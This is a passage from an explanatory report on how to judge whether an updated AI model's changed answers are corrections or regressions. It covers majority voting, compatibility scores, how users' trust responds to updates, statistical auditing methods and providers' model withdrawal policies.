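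*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, beat the models' majority vote by about six points, so it must have been right on at least 19 questions that the majority got wrong. An auditor who used the majority vote as the answer key would have marked those right answers as errors. If Gemini had been an update to a weaker model, some of its corrections could have looked like regressions.

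The study concludes that majority voting does not help, because models that failed a question tended to choose the same wrong option. That conclusion is too strong for someone who doesn't know which model is best, since the vote beat the 15 models' average of 74.6% by nearly ten points and outscored all but four of them. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with eleven models that sorted texts into categories. The vote didn't always beat the best model, but it was a reasonable substitute for human labels when nobody could identify the best model in advance.

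Voting can't correct an error that every model makes, and every model got five of the Colombian questions wrong. One depended on a government resolution that the models had not received. In two others, the right option was "both" or "none", which models tended to avoid.

### Predicting how good a vote will be

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derived a formula for how often a vote will be right. It uses the models' average accuracy *a*, their error correlation *ρ*, and the share *s* of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong answer. The formula assumes that questions vary in difficulty, and chooses the amount of variation that produces the measured correlation. The chance that all *n* models are wrong is then a product of *n* factors:

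all wrong = product of [(1 − *a*) × *k* + *j*] / (*k* + *j*) for *j* = 0 to *n* − 1, where *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1

Multiplying this by *s*ⁿ gives the chance that they all share the same wrong answer, which comparing their answers cannot detect. The table below applies the formula to four answers that are each right 80% of the time, using the average correlations Liu measured.

| Source of the four answers | Error correlation | All four wrong |
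|---|---|---|
| Independent models (hypothetical) | 0 | 0.2% |
| Models from different families | 0.47 | 6.4% |
| Models from the same family | 0.52 | 7.5% |
| One model asked four times | 0.68 | 11.2% |

Liu used a refined version of the formula, which allows for several popular wrong answers, to predict the accuracy of votes by a panel of Qwen, DeepSeek, Claude and Kimi models. Across seven tests, the predictions were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. The largest error was on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, where the predicted accuracy was 53% and the actual accuracy was 43%.

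The prediction requires an answer key, even though the vote doesn't, because accuracy, error correlation and the share of popular wrong answers can't be measured without knowing which answers are wrong. Liu estimates that a few hundred marked questions are enough. An auditor with those could also use them to compare the two versions directly.

A unanimous panel is more reliable on some subjects than on others. On the mathematics test MATH-500, all four models agreed on 85% of the problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA's science questions, unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time. Liu examined the six GPQA questions on which the panel agreed but was marked wrong. Two of the answers were right but in a form that the grading software rejected. In one of the real errors, all four models gave the energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram.

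### When an outside model helps more than another version

A third model can break the tie when two versions disagree. In the yes-or-no example, the versions are both right on 75% of the questions and differ on 15%. If *t* is the third model's accuracy on those 15%, a majority vote of the three is right on:

75% + 15% × *t*

The vote beats the new version's 85% only if *t* is above two thirds, the new version's own accuracy on the questions where the two versions differ. An earlier version from the same family that always sided with the old one would be right on a third of these questions, and the vote would only match the old version's 80%. An outside model that is right on 80% of them would raise the vote to 87%. But if an outside model is right more than 88% of the time, both on these questions and on all the others, its own answers are more accurate than the vote.

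An outside model therefore has to be accurate on the disputed questions. Other studies disagree on whether related models share more errors than unrelated ones, and Liu's results are mixed too. Errors were less correlated between families than within one on average over five tests, but not on every test:

| Test | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.45 | 0.48 |
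| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.51 | 0.56 |

On three of the five tests, the models from one family had slightly less correlated errors. They were Qwen models of different sizes, so the comparison doesn't directly test successive versions. The largest difference between the columns comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

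The benefit of combining different models also varied. Liu compared voting among different models with voting among repeated answers from one model, at the same average accuracy. Voting among different models gained 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but between −0.8 and 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA. In the Colombian study, the models' answers grouped more by ability than by developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

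## How do people respond when an updated system changes its answers?

People who use a system learn over time where it tends to fail. An accountant might find that a chatbot explains tax rules well but makes mistakes when adding long columns of figures, and so check only the sums. An update can make this knowledge outdated. If the new version adds correctly but misstates some tax rules, an accountant who still checks only the sums will miss those mistakes, even if the new version makes fewer errors overall.

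*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. The program is right 95% of the time, and after a year she knows she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors, so she may make wrong decisions about some elderly patients.

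### A better adviser and a worse result

Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. A simulated AI called Marvin gave advice that was right 80% of the time. For each object, a player could accept the advice or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16, so a player who always accepted would earn nothing on average. To make money, players had to work out from the results which objects Marvin got wrong, such as all blue squares.

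The game lasted 150 rounds, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. In one group, the update was compatible, meaning it introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. In another group, Marvin made fewer errors in total but failed on some objects it used to get right. The compatible update raised players' earnings, but players with the incompatible update earned less than those with no update, because they had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

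The running example, which has the same two accuracies of 80% and 85%, shows how this can happen. A player who knows exactly when the old version fails accepts its advice on 80 of 100 objects and earns $3.20. If the player accepts advice on the same 80 objects after the update, four of those answers are wrong, and the earnings fall by 80 cents to $2.40. The player gains nothing from the nine corrections, because they are on objects where the player still doesn't accept advice. Even a player who learned the new version's errors perfectly would earn only $3.40, 20 cents more than before the update.

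Relearning was fairly easy in the game because the errors followed a simple rule and players saw the result of every decision. Chatbot users often never find out whether an answer was right, so they may rely on outdated knowledge for much longer.

### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure how many of the old version's right answers survive an update:

compatibility score = questions both versions get right / questions the old version got right

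In the running example, the new version keeps 76 of the old version's 80 right answers, for a score of 95%. The score is 100% minus the negative flip rate over the old version's right answers, so it also requires an answer key. It ignores corrections, and an unchanged model scores 100%.

The researchers also trained simple programs to predict whether convicts would reoffend, whether patients would die in hospital and whether borrowers would fail to repay. For each task, they trained one program on 200 examples and then a new one on 5,000. The new programs were better at ranking cases by risk, but their compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%.

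The lowest score, 40%, needs some caution because that program's accuracy may have fallen. Its AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the paper does not report how many cases the program classified correctly. On a yes-or-no question, a program that loses 60% of its old right answers can become more accurate only if it was right less than 62.5% of the time before.

### Preserving right answers or preserving errors

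Training normally minimises a loss, *L*, which measures how wrong a model's predictions are. Bansal and colleagues added a second term that counts only the examples the old version got right:

new loss = *L* + λ × *L* on examples the old version got right

A larger λ increases the penalty for spoiling an answer the old version got right. In their tests, compatibility at first rose with little loss of accuracy, but further increases brought larger losses, because with a large λ the examples the old version got wrong have little influence on training. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant that gives the two terms the weights 1 − λ and λ. At λ = 1, the examples the old version got wrong don't count at all, so nothing in the training rewards correcting them.

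One objection to compatible updates is that they may preserve old errors. Methods that make the new version imitate the old one everywhere do this. Bansal and colleagues tried such a method, and it gave a worse combination of accuracy and compatibility than the penalty on new errors. That penalty doesn't reward repeating an error, but it needs an answer key to identify the old version's right answers. If the key contains the same error as the old version, the penalty protects the error. Without a key, a developer who preserves old answers does so without knowing which are right.

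Perfect compatibility may also be impossible. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, trained a small image classifier on 1,000 pictures of house numbers. They chose the direction of each training step so that it should not make the model worse on any single picture. This prevented many, but not all, regressions during training.

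An update can improve a system's average accuracy but make it less accurate for a particular user. Martinez and colleagues describe a doctor who specialises in moles on the face and uses a program that is right 70% of the time. An update raises its overall accuracy to 90% but lowers it to 60% for moles on the face. If the doctor notices, she may stop trusting the program altogether and lose its better advice on other moles. If she doesn't notice, she will keep trusting advice that has become worse.

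The researchers therefore gave more weight to the kinds of cases a particular user brings. This improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 20% on average and by more than 300% for one user, but it made the trade-off slightly worse for three of the ten users in the same data set.

### Do people notice an update?

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people can tell that a system has changed without being told. They asked 252 people to identify portraits from the American Civil War using face recognition. Each person did eight searches, and each search used either a 2017 model or a better 2021 model, chosen at random. The searches covered seven photos, one of which came up twice, once with each model. After each search, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous one.

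Participants judged correctly whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed, but also in 62% of the cases where it had not. In signal-detection terms, they had a low criterion for reporting a change and no sensitivity to one. This is surprising because the old model returned 378 results per search on average and the new one only 20, and participants saw the numbers for both searches when judging. But nearly every search used a different photo, so participants could attribute the difference to the photo. Chatbot users who ask different questions before and after an update face the same difficulty.

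Participants nevertheless rated the new model's results as more accurate than the old model's (34 versus 18 on a scale from −100 to 100). They could apparently judge the quality of results to some extent without recognising that the model had changed. They also found 63% of the correct matches in the new model's results, compared with 56% in the old model's. Mohanty and colleagues consider this a minimal improvement in how well people and the model perform together. However, the measure counts only correct matches that the search returned, so it leaves out one of the new model's main advantages, that it returned more correct matches.

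### Do people assume that newer is better?

In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) cite earlier research in which people with little knowledge of AI expected a system to correct its errors and improve by itself. An experiment in *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) suggests that many people accept updates that make a system worse. The 280 participants watched a simulated agent collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. They corrected its moves, then decided whether to accept an updated agent. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent better or worse.

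Before choosing between the old and new agents, some participants saw both play side by side on the board the participants had just corrected. Others saw them play on the board where the two agents' scores differed most. When the new agent was worse on average across 18 boards, the first group correctly rejected the update in only 42% of choices, compared with 73% in the second group.

Solomon and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to assume that feedback helps. The evidence the first group saw was also misleading. In another group, which received every update automatically, 74% of the updates improved the agent on the corrected board, but only 65% improved it across all boards. At these rates, at least a quarter of the updates that did not help overall looked like improvements on the corrected board. Participants had also shaped the updates with their own corrections, so they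 may have viewed the results more favourably than chatbot users would view a company's update.

People don't always prefer the model labelled "new". In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues followed ten regular users of a photo identification website for two weeks. The users knew that one of two face recognition models was new, but not how it differed. They preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and a combination of both for 19. They also formed contradictory theories about the models. One user thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another thought the old one considered a wider range of features. A third thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time.

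### What a notice does to trust

Design guidelines recommend telling users when an AI system changes. Without a notice, people may miss the update, but a notice can also raise their trust more than the update justifies.

In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (2024), Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves had 300 people judge whether a simulated AI had correctly identified animals or shapes. Some of the animals and shapes were familiar, such as cats and circles. Others were rare animals or invented shapes, so most participants could not check the AI's answers. Participants received no feedback. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten rounds, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten.

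Before the last ten rounds, some participants read a message in which the AI acknowledged that they had lost trust in it. Depending on the group, the AI then apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced that its model had been updated. The announcement of an update raised trust the most, to above its level after the first ten rounds, although the AI was no more accurate than in those rounds. Trust was about 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale than in the group that received no message. A promise to do better had no clear effect.

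The announcement was more persuasive than a typical changelog entry because it also expressed hope that participants would trust the AI again. Pareek and colleagues did not test an announcement without a real improvement, so their experiment doesn't show whether people would also trust an update that made the AI worse.

Participants used the answers they could check to judge the rest. If the AI had just identified a familiar animal or shape correctly, the odds that they would accept its next answer about an unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times as high. Yet they judged answers about unfamiliar animals and shapes correctly only about half the time. A chatbot user might similarly trust a new version's medical advice because it answers easy questions well. That trust can be misplaced because an update may not improve every subject. Qwen3 improved in three subjects but got worse at law.

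People may also judge an update by the reasons a system gives. Wang and Yin asked participants to decide whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default, and announced a model update halfway through. After the update, every group received the same recommendations but different explanations. Participants noticed when the explanations changed, but the change had no reliable effect on how often they followed the recommendations. It did affect how much they said they trusted the model, at least for loans, where they had some prior knowledge. Their trust depended partly on whether the new explanations fitted what they already believed, and such a fit is weak evidence that an answer is right.

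### Trusting the newer answer or trusting neither

These experiments used face recognition, simple classifiers, simulated advisers and game-playing agents, but no language models. Participants also mostly saw different cases before and after an update, whereas the woman with the thyroid question has two contradictory answers to the same question. So it is uncertain how strongly chatbot users favour a newer answer, or whether a contradiction makes them distrust both answers.

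How people should respond is easier to work out, because it depends on the chance that each answer is right and on the cost of an error. In the running example, the new version is right on 60% of the changed answers and 89% of the unchanged ones. The table applies the payments from the Marvin game to 100 questions, along with a milder version in which a wrong answer costs only 4 cents.

| Response | Wrong answer costs 16 cents | Wrong answer costs 4 cents |
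|---|---|---|
| Accept all of the new version's answers | $1.00 | $2.80 |
| Accept all of the old version's answers | $0.00 | $2.40 |
| Accept only unchanged answers | $1.60 | $2.68 |
| Accept no answers | $0.00 | $0.00 |

Trusting the newer answer is the best of these responses when errors do little harm. When errors do serious harm, it is better to trust neither answer where the versions disagree, because accepting an answer is worthwhile only if it is right more than 80% of the time. Distrusting the new version altogether is a mistake in both cases, since it also means giving up the unchanged answers.

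A wrong decision about radioactive iodine could have serious consequences for the woman. If the new version is better at questions like hers, its recommendation is more likely to be right than the earlier advice against treatment. But a 60% chance is too low to act on, so she has good reason to consult a doctor before following either answer.

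## How can an auditor find out which it was?

A patient who gets two different answers can ask a doctor which is right, but a hospital whose chatbot serves thousands of patients may face hundreds of changed answers after an update, too many for its doctors to read. An auditor can still estimate how many are corrections and how many are regressions by first ruling out the explanations that are easiest to check, then having doctors review a sample of the remaining answers.

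### Before an expert looks

The auditor first records the exact model version, full prompt, settings, available tools and date. The recorded name should always refer to the same version, but it isn't always obvious from a name whether it does. According to Anthropic, "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a single snapshot although it contains no date, while the older "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the latest dated snapshot of that model. OpenAI moved its "chat-latest" pointer again on 24 November 2026, according to its changelog.

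Auditors can control fewer settings than they used to. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature as removed from the API version dated 21 October 2026, along with two settings that limit sampling to the most likely tokens. Google deprecated the same three settings in July. Where auditors can no longer set temperature to zero, repeating the question matters even more.

The next step is therefore to ask both versions each question several times, in new conversations, because the same model's answers can vary between runs. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed test items in one run and 8 in another, but gave the same verdict on only 11. An auditor who mistook the two runs for two versions would have counted four regressions and three corrections. The auditor can avoid most such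 false alarms by comparing each version's most common answer over, say, five runs.

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2024), Ma, Yang and Kästner repeated questions 20 times to measure how much a model's answers varied. In 64% of the regressions they found, the answers didn't vary at all.

The auditor then checks whether the question has one right answer, and whether a new guideline changed that answer between the two dates. The question may also leave out an important detail, such as the size of the tumour, so that each version's answer fits a different case. The auditor can easily test for this by adding the missing detail and asking both versions again. If they now agree, the omission probably caused the change.

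Many answers contain parts that anyone can check. An auditor can look up whether a cited guideline exists and contains the advice, redo a calculation, or run a program against tests. These checks refute answers more often than they confirm them. If a version of the model recommends radioactive iodine because it misread 8 mm as 8 cm, its reasoning is wrong, but the recommendation could still be right for another reason.

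Experts judge the remaining changed answers. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used disagreement between models from different companies in a similar way, to decide which categories in a set of labelling instructions most needed expert attention. Its measure is 0 when all models choose the same label and 1 when each chooses a different one. With only two versions of a model, every changed answer scores 1, so the measure can't show which ones most need an expert. If there are too many for the experts to read, the auditor should draw a random sample of the changed answers rather than pick the most striking cases. An answer in the sample that a calculation has already settled still counts as judged, because leaving it out would bias the sample towards hard questions.

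### Fifty judgements instead of 350

An unchanged answer is either right for both versions or wrong for both, so it doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. The auditor therefore needs experts to judge only the changed answers to find out which version is better.

Suppose an auditor puts 1,000 questions to both versions and 150 answers change. Experts judge a random 50 of these and find 30 corrections, 13 regressions and 7 cases in which both answers are wrong. Then:

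estimated gain = churn × (corrections − regressions) / answers judged

estimated gain = 15% × (30 − 13) / 50 = 5.1 percentage points

To find the uncertainty, score each correction as 1, each regression as −1 and each wrong-to-wrong change as 0. The 50 scores have a standard deviation of 0.87. The last factor below accounts for the fact that the experts have already judged a third of all the changed answers:

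standard error = 15% × 0.87 / √50 × √(1 − 50/150) = 1.5 points

The 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so the gain on these 1,000 questions is probably between 2 and 8 points. For other questions of the same kind, the range widens to between 1 and 9 points, because a different set of 1,000 questions would have produced a different number of changes.

A random sample of 50 from all 1,000 questions would include only seven or eight changed answers, and the estimate would be uncertain by about ten points either way. An auditor would need to judge about 350 random questions to match the precision of the 50 targeted judgements.

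This saving depends on accuracy being the measure. Some auditors use the F1 score instead, especially when a program has to find rare cases:

F1 = 2 × correct "yes" answers / (cases that are really "yes" + all "yes" answers given)

Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten items and two programs, here called A and B. They disagree on three items, where A answers "yes" and B "no", and only one of the three is really a "yes". B is therefore more accurate, whatever the truth about the other seven. On those, both programs answer "yes" three times and "no" four times. Suppose three of the seven are really "yes":

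| Where the other three "yes" cases are | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|
| Among the shared "no" answers | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Among the shared "yes" answers | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The winner changes even though the judgements on the disputed items stay the same. In tests on sets of 500 items, the programs disagreed on an average of about 55. The most efficient of three ways to choose further items needed about 20 more labels to pick a program whose F1 score was at most 0.01 below the other's.

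### Thirty corrections against thirteen regressions

McNemar's test asks whether chance alone could explain the surplus of corrections. If corrections and regressions were equally likely, the 43 cases in which exactly one version is right would be like 43 tosses of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 13, in either direction, is:

*p* = 2 × sum of C(43, *k*) / 2⁴³ for *k* = 0 to 13 = 1.4%

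C(43, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 43 cases. The result is below the usual 5% limit, so the new version is probably more accurate on questions like these. The test excludes the seven wrong-to-wrong changes, but they make the estimated gain smaller.

There is also a shortcut for larger numbers, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses to compare models:

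χ² = (|corrections − regressions| − 1)² / (corrections + regressions)

Here the test gives 16² / 43 = 5.95, a p-value of 1.5%. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 such cases.

The test needs few cases when most of the changes go the same way. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one method fixes eight of another's errors and spoils one right answer. If fixes and new errors were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.9% of the time. But with five cases or fewer, that probability can't fall below 5%, even if all of them are corrections.

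### Small gains need thousands of questions

Suppose the update had raised accuracy by one point instead of five, with 70 corrections and 60 regressions among the 150 changed answers. A sample of 50 would typically contain about 23 corrections and 20 regressions. If corrections and regressions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 76% of the time. The estimated change in accuracy would range from a loss of two points to a gain of four.

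Judging all 150 answers would show that the new version is exactly one percentage point better on these 1,000 questions, but not whether it is better on such questions in general. If corrections and regressions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 70 to 60 would still occur 43% of the time.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of questions an auditor needs. With the usual limit of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain *g*, it comes to:

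questions needed = 7.85 × (corrections + regressions − *g*²) / *g*²

Here, corrections and regressions are shares of all questions. The table assumes that they total 13%, as in the running example, and that the experts judge every changed answer.

| Real gain | Questions for both versions | Changed answers to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 400 | 60 |
| 3 points | 1,130 | 170 |
| 2 points | 2,540 | 380 |
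| 1 point | 10,200 | 1,530 |

Public model rankings often use too few questions to detect the gaps they show. Kotawala examined the top ten models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard with 12,032 questions and found that the test was too small to detect the reported gap for four of the nine pairs of adjacent models. On HellaSwag, which had 10,042 questions, 0.46 points separated gemma-7B from Llama-3-8B. The usual approximation gave a p-value of 4.9% and the exact test gave 5.4%, so the gap was significant at the 5% level only under the approximation.

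### A look at the unchanged answers

The 50 judgements measure the gain, but not how accurate either version is. A gain of five points could take a model from 80% to 85% or from 40% to 45%. To find out which, and to find errors that both versions make, experts also have to judge some of the 850 unchanged answers.

Suppose they judge 40 of these and find 36 right and 4 wrong. About 10% of the unchanged answers, or 85 in all, are then probably shared errors. Adding the two samples together gives each version's accuracy:

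new version = 15% × 30/50 + 85% × 36/40 = 85.5%

old version = 15% × 13/50 + 85% × 36/40 = 80.4%

Both figures are uncertain by about eight points either way, but the difference between them is uncertain by only three, because any error in the small sample of unchanged answers shifts both figures together.

If the experts find no error among the 40, up to about 7% of the unchanged answers, or about 60, could still be wrong. A hospital worried about a particular kind of shared error, such as advice from an outdated guideline, should therefore take extra samples from questions where that error is likely. The accuracy estimate must exclude these extra samples because they are not typical.

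### Judging without knowing which answer is newer

An expert who knows which answer came from the new version may favour it, or may look harder for mistakes in it, so the auditor should hide the versions' names and show the two answers in random order. Style can still reveal the version, for example if one version always answers in bullet points. If the answers are simple recommendations, someone else can shorten each one to the recommendation itself, such as "radioactive iodine" or "no radioactive iodine", before the expert sees it.

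The expert needs more choices than "A" and "B", because both answers may be acceptable, both may be wrong, or the question may be impossible to answer as it stands. If the form forces a choice, experts will guess on such questions and make the result less reliable. Ordinary mistakes do the same. If an expert confused corrections with regressions in one case out of ten, the 30 corrections and 13 regressions would be counted as about 28 and 15, and the estimated gain would shrink from 5.1 points to 4.1.

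Having two experts judge each answer independently shows which items are disputed. It also helps to have a scheme for sorting these out, particularly when an existing answer key contradicts a model. Härtel (2026), in *Agentic Repository Mining*, used one with four diagnoses. The study had language models classify pieces of software projects, for instance whether a change to a program fixed a fault or tidied up the code. In 254 of 648 cases, at least two of the main approaches tested disagreed with the answer key. Härtel examined 100 of them:

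| Diagnosis | Meaning | Cases | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update label | The answer key is wrong | 37 | Correct the key and mark both versions again |
| Keep label | The models are wrong | 17 | Leave the marks as they are |
| Specification | The question allows several answers | 40 | Count neither a correction nor a regression |
| Unresolvable | There is not enough information | 6 | Set the question aside and report it |

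The models were clearly at fault in only 17 of the 100 cases. One of the errors in the answer key was a change originally labelled "corrective". Its description mentioned a "fix", but the change only replaced one way of checking for an empty list with a neater one.

The number of wrong labels is high partly because of one set of questions about security flaws, which accounts for 20 of the 37. Härtel had created the answer key for that set in earlier work without using the discussion around each comment, which the models later received. Experts who judge a chatbot's answers should therefore see everything the chatbot received, including earlier messages and uploaded test results.

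Härtel's review, like the dictionary editors' review of GPT-5.5's answers, covered only cases in which models contradicted the key, which tends to favour the models. An auditor comparing versions can introduce a similar bias by reviewing only the regressions. Suppose the auditor rechecks the 13 regressions and finds that the key was wrong and the new version right in three, and that the question was unclear in two. The count becomes 33 corrections to 8 regressions, and the estimated gain rises from 5.1 to 7.5 points. But the 30 original corrections, still unreviewed, may contain just as many mistakes in the new version's favour. A fair review covers both groups, or a random sample of each.

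### Results by topic

In ordinary software testing, developers keep a list of tests that the old version passed and treat a single failure after an update as a sign of a fault. Ma, Yang and Kästner found in 2023 that this doesn't work for language models. They compared five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models as filters for toxic comments, treating each pair as a possible update. Overall, 10.9% of the individual answers went from right to wrong, so this method would have raised alarms constantly. Total accuracy was too coarse to show what had gone wrong. They proposed testing groups of similar questions instead, and raising an alarm when a group's score falls by more than a set amount.

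In their set of discussions from the programming site GitHub, 90% of the regressions concerned toxic discussions, which made up 43% of the set. The update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 lowered accuracy on the GitHub discussions by 17 points on average but raised it by 12 points on a set of general internet comments. The researchers suspected that a new training method was the cause. If the new model labeled fewer texts as toxic, that would explain both results, since 57% of the discussions but 96% of the comments were harmless. An auditor would see such a shift by splitting the results into toxic and harmless texts.

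The best prompt can also change. A detailed description of toxicity worked best on the general comments with each of the first four models. With the fifth, a short instruction with two examples was 8.7 points more accurate. A company that tests a new version only with its old prompt may wrongly conclude that the model is worse when the prompt is outdated.

Splitting the results by subject requires more judgements. Suppose 12 of the 50 judged answers concern medicine, and these include 3 corrections and 7 regressions. The update would then appear to have helped elsewhere and done harm in the field that matters most to a hospital. But if corrections and regressions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 34% of the time, so the experts should judge the remaining changed answers about medicine before anyone decides. If all 36 changed answers about medicine include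 9 corrections and 21 regressions, that probability falls to 4%.

The auditor should choose the topics before seeing the results. With ten topics and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Results on questions about the same subject may also rise and fall together, so a large test may contain less information than its size suggests. When Kotawala allowed for this across MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, the number of undecided pairs rose from four to six out of nine.

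### When the old version is gone

The main providers publish how much notice they give before they withdraw a version:

| Provider | Notice before withdrawal | Requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Fail |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for general models and 3 months for specialised ones; previews may get only 2 weeks | Fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | Varies; about four weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro | May go to a newer model |

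Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on 30 November 2026 and will withdraw Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days after the announcement. OpenAI lists GPT-5 for shutdown on 11 December 2026. It allows exceptions to its notice periods for safety or legal reasons, and it lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with only three months' notice, without explaining why.

Google's practice is the most likely to mislead an auditor. On 18 September 2026, Google announced that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. On 2 November it deprecated two of them. Since 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements. An auditor who missed this and tried to rerun Gemini 2.5 Pro in December would be comparing newer models with each other,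 and might conclude that the update had changed almost nothing. On Google's cloud platform, by contrast, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to that platform's documentation.

Auditors can still use some withdrawn models. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, so a version may still be available there after Anthropic has withdrawn it. Anthropic also preserves the weights of its retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again at some point. So far, it has kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying subscribers, and to others on request, but it doesn't promise to do this for every model. OpenAI sometimes sells continued access to large customers. Only models with downloadable weights are safe from withdrawal, because an auditor can keep a copy.

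The surest precaution is to run the test questions several times on the old version as soon as the provider announces its retirement, and to store the answers outside the provider's tools, which may close too. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its service for evaluating models to close on 30 November 2026. If nobody ran the questions before the old version became unavailable, experts can still judge whether a saved answer was right, but they can't establish whether the old version usually gave that answer, so they can't tell whether the update caused the change.

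### One user and one answer

A user with a single changed answer can't estimate a gain, but the same steps apply on a small scale. If little depends on the answer, the user need only ask again in two or three new conversations and look up whatever is easy to check. If the new answer stays the same and the user finds no evidence against it, they can accept it, unless the new version is known to be worse in that field. For a simple factual question, such as which animal is the loudest on Earth, checking an encyclopedia is quicker.

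If an error could do serious harm, the user should act on neither answer yet. The woman with the thyroid question can save both answers with their dates and check the facts each relies on, such as the size of her tumour and whether it had spread, against her medical report. An answer that gets her tumour size wrong is unreliable, whichever version wrote it. She can also look up the guideline the answers cite and check that it is current.

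She should then ask her doctor for a recommendation before mentioning the chatbot, so that neither answer influences it. Afterwards she can show the doctor both answers, without saying which is newer, and ask what in her case supports either one. She would need this appointment even if both versions of the chatbot had given the same advice, because they could have made the same mistake.
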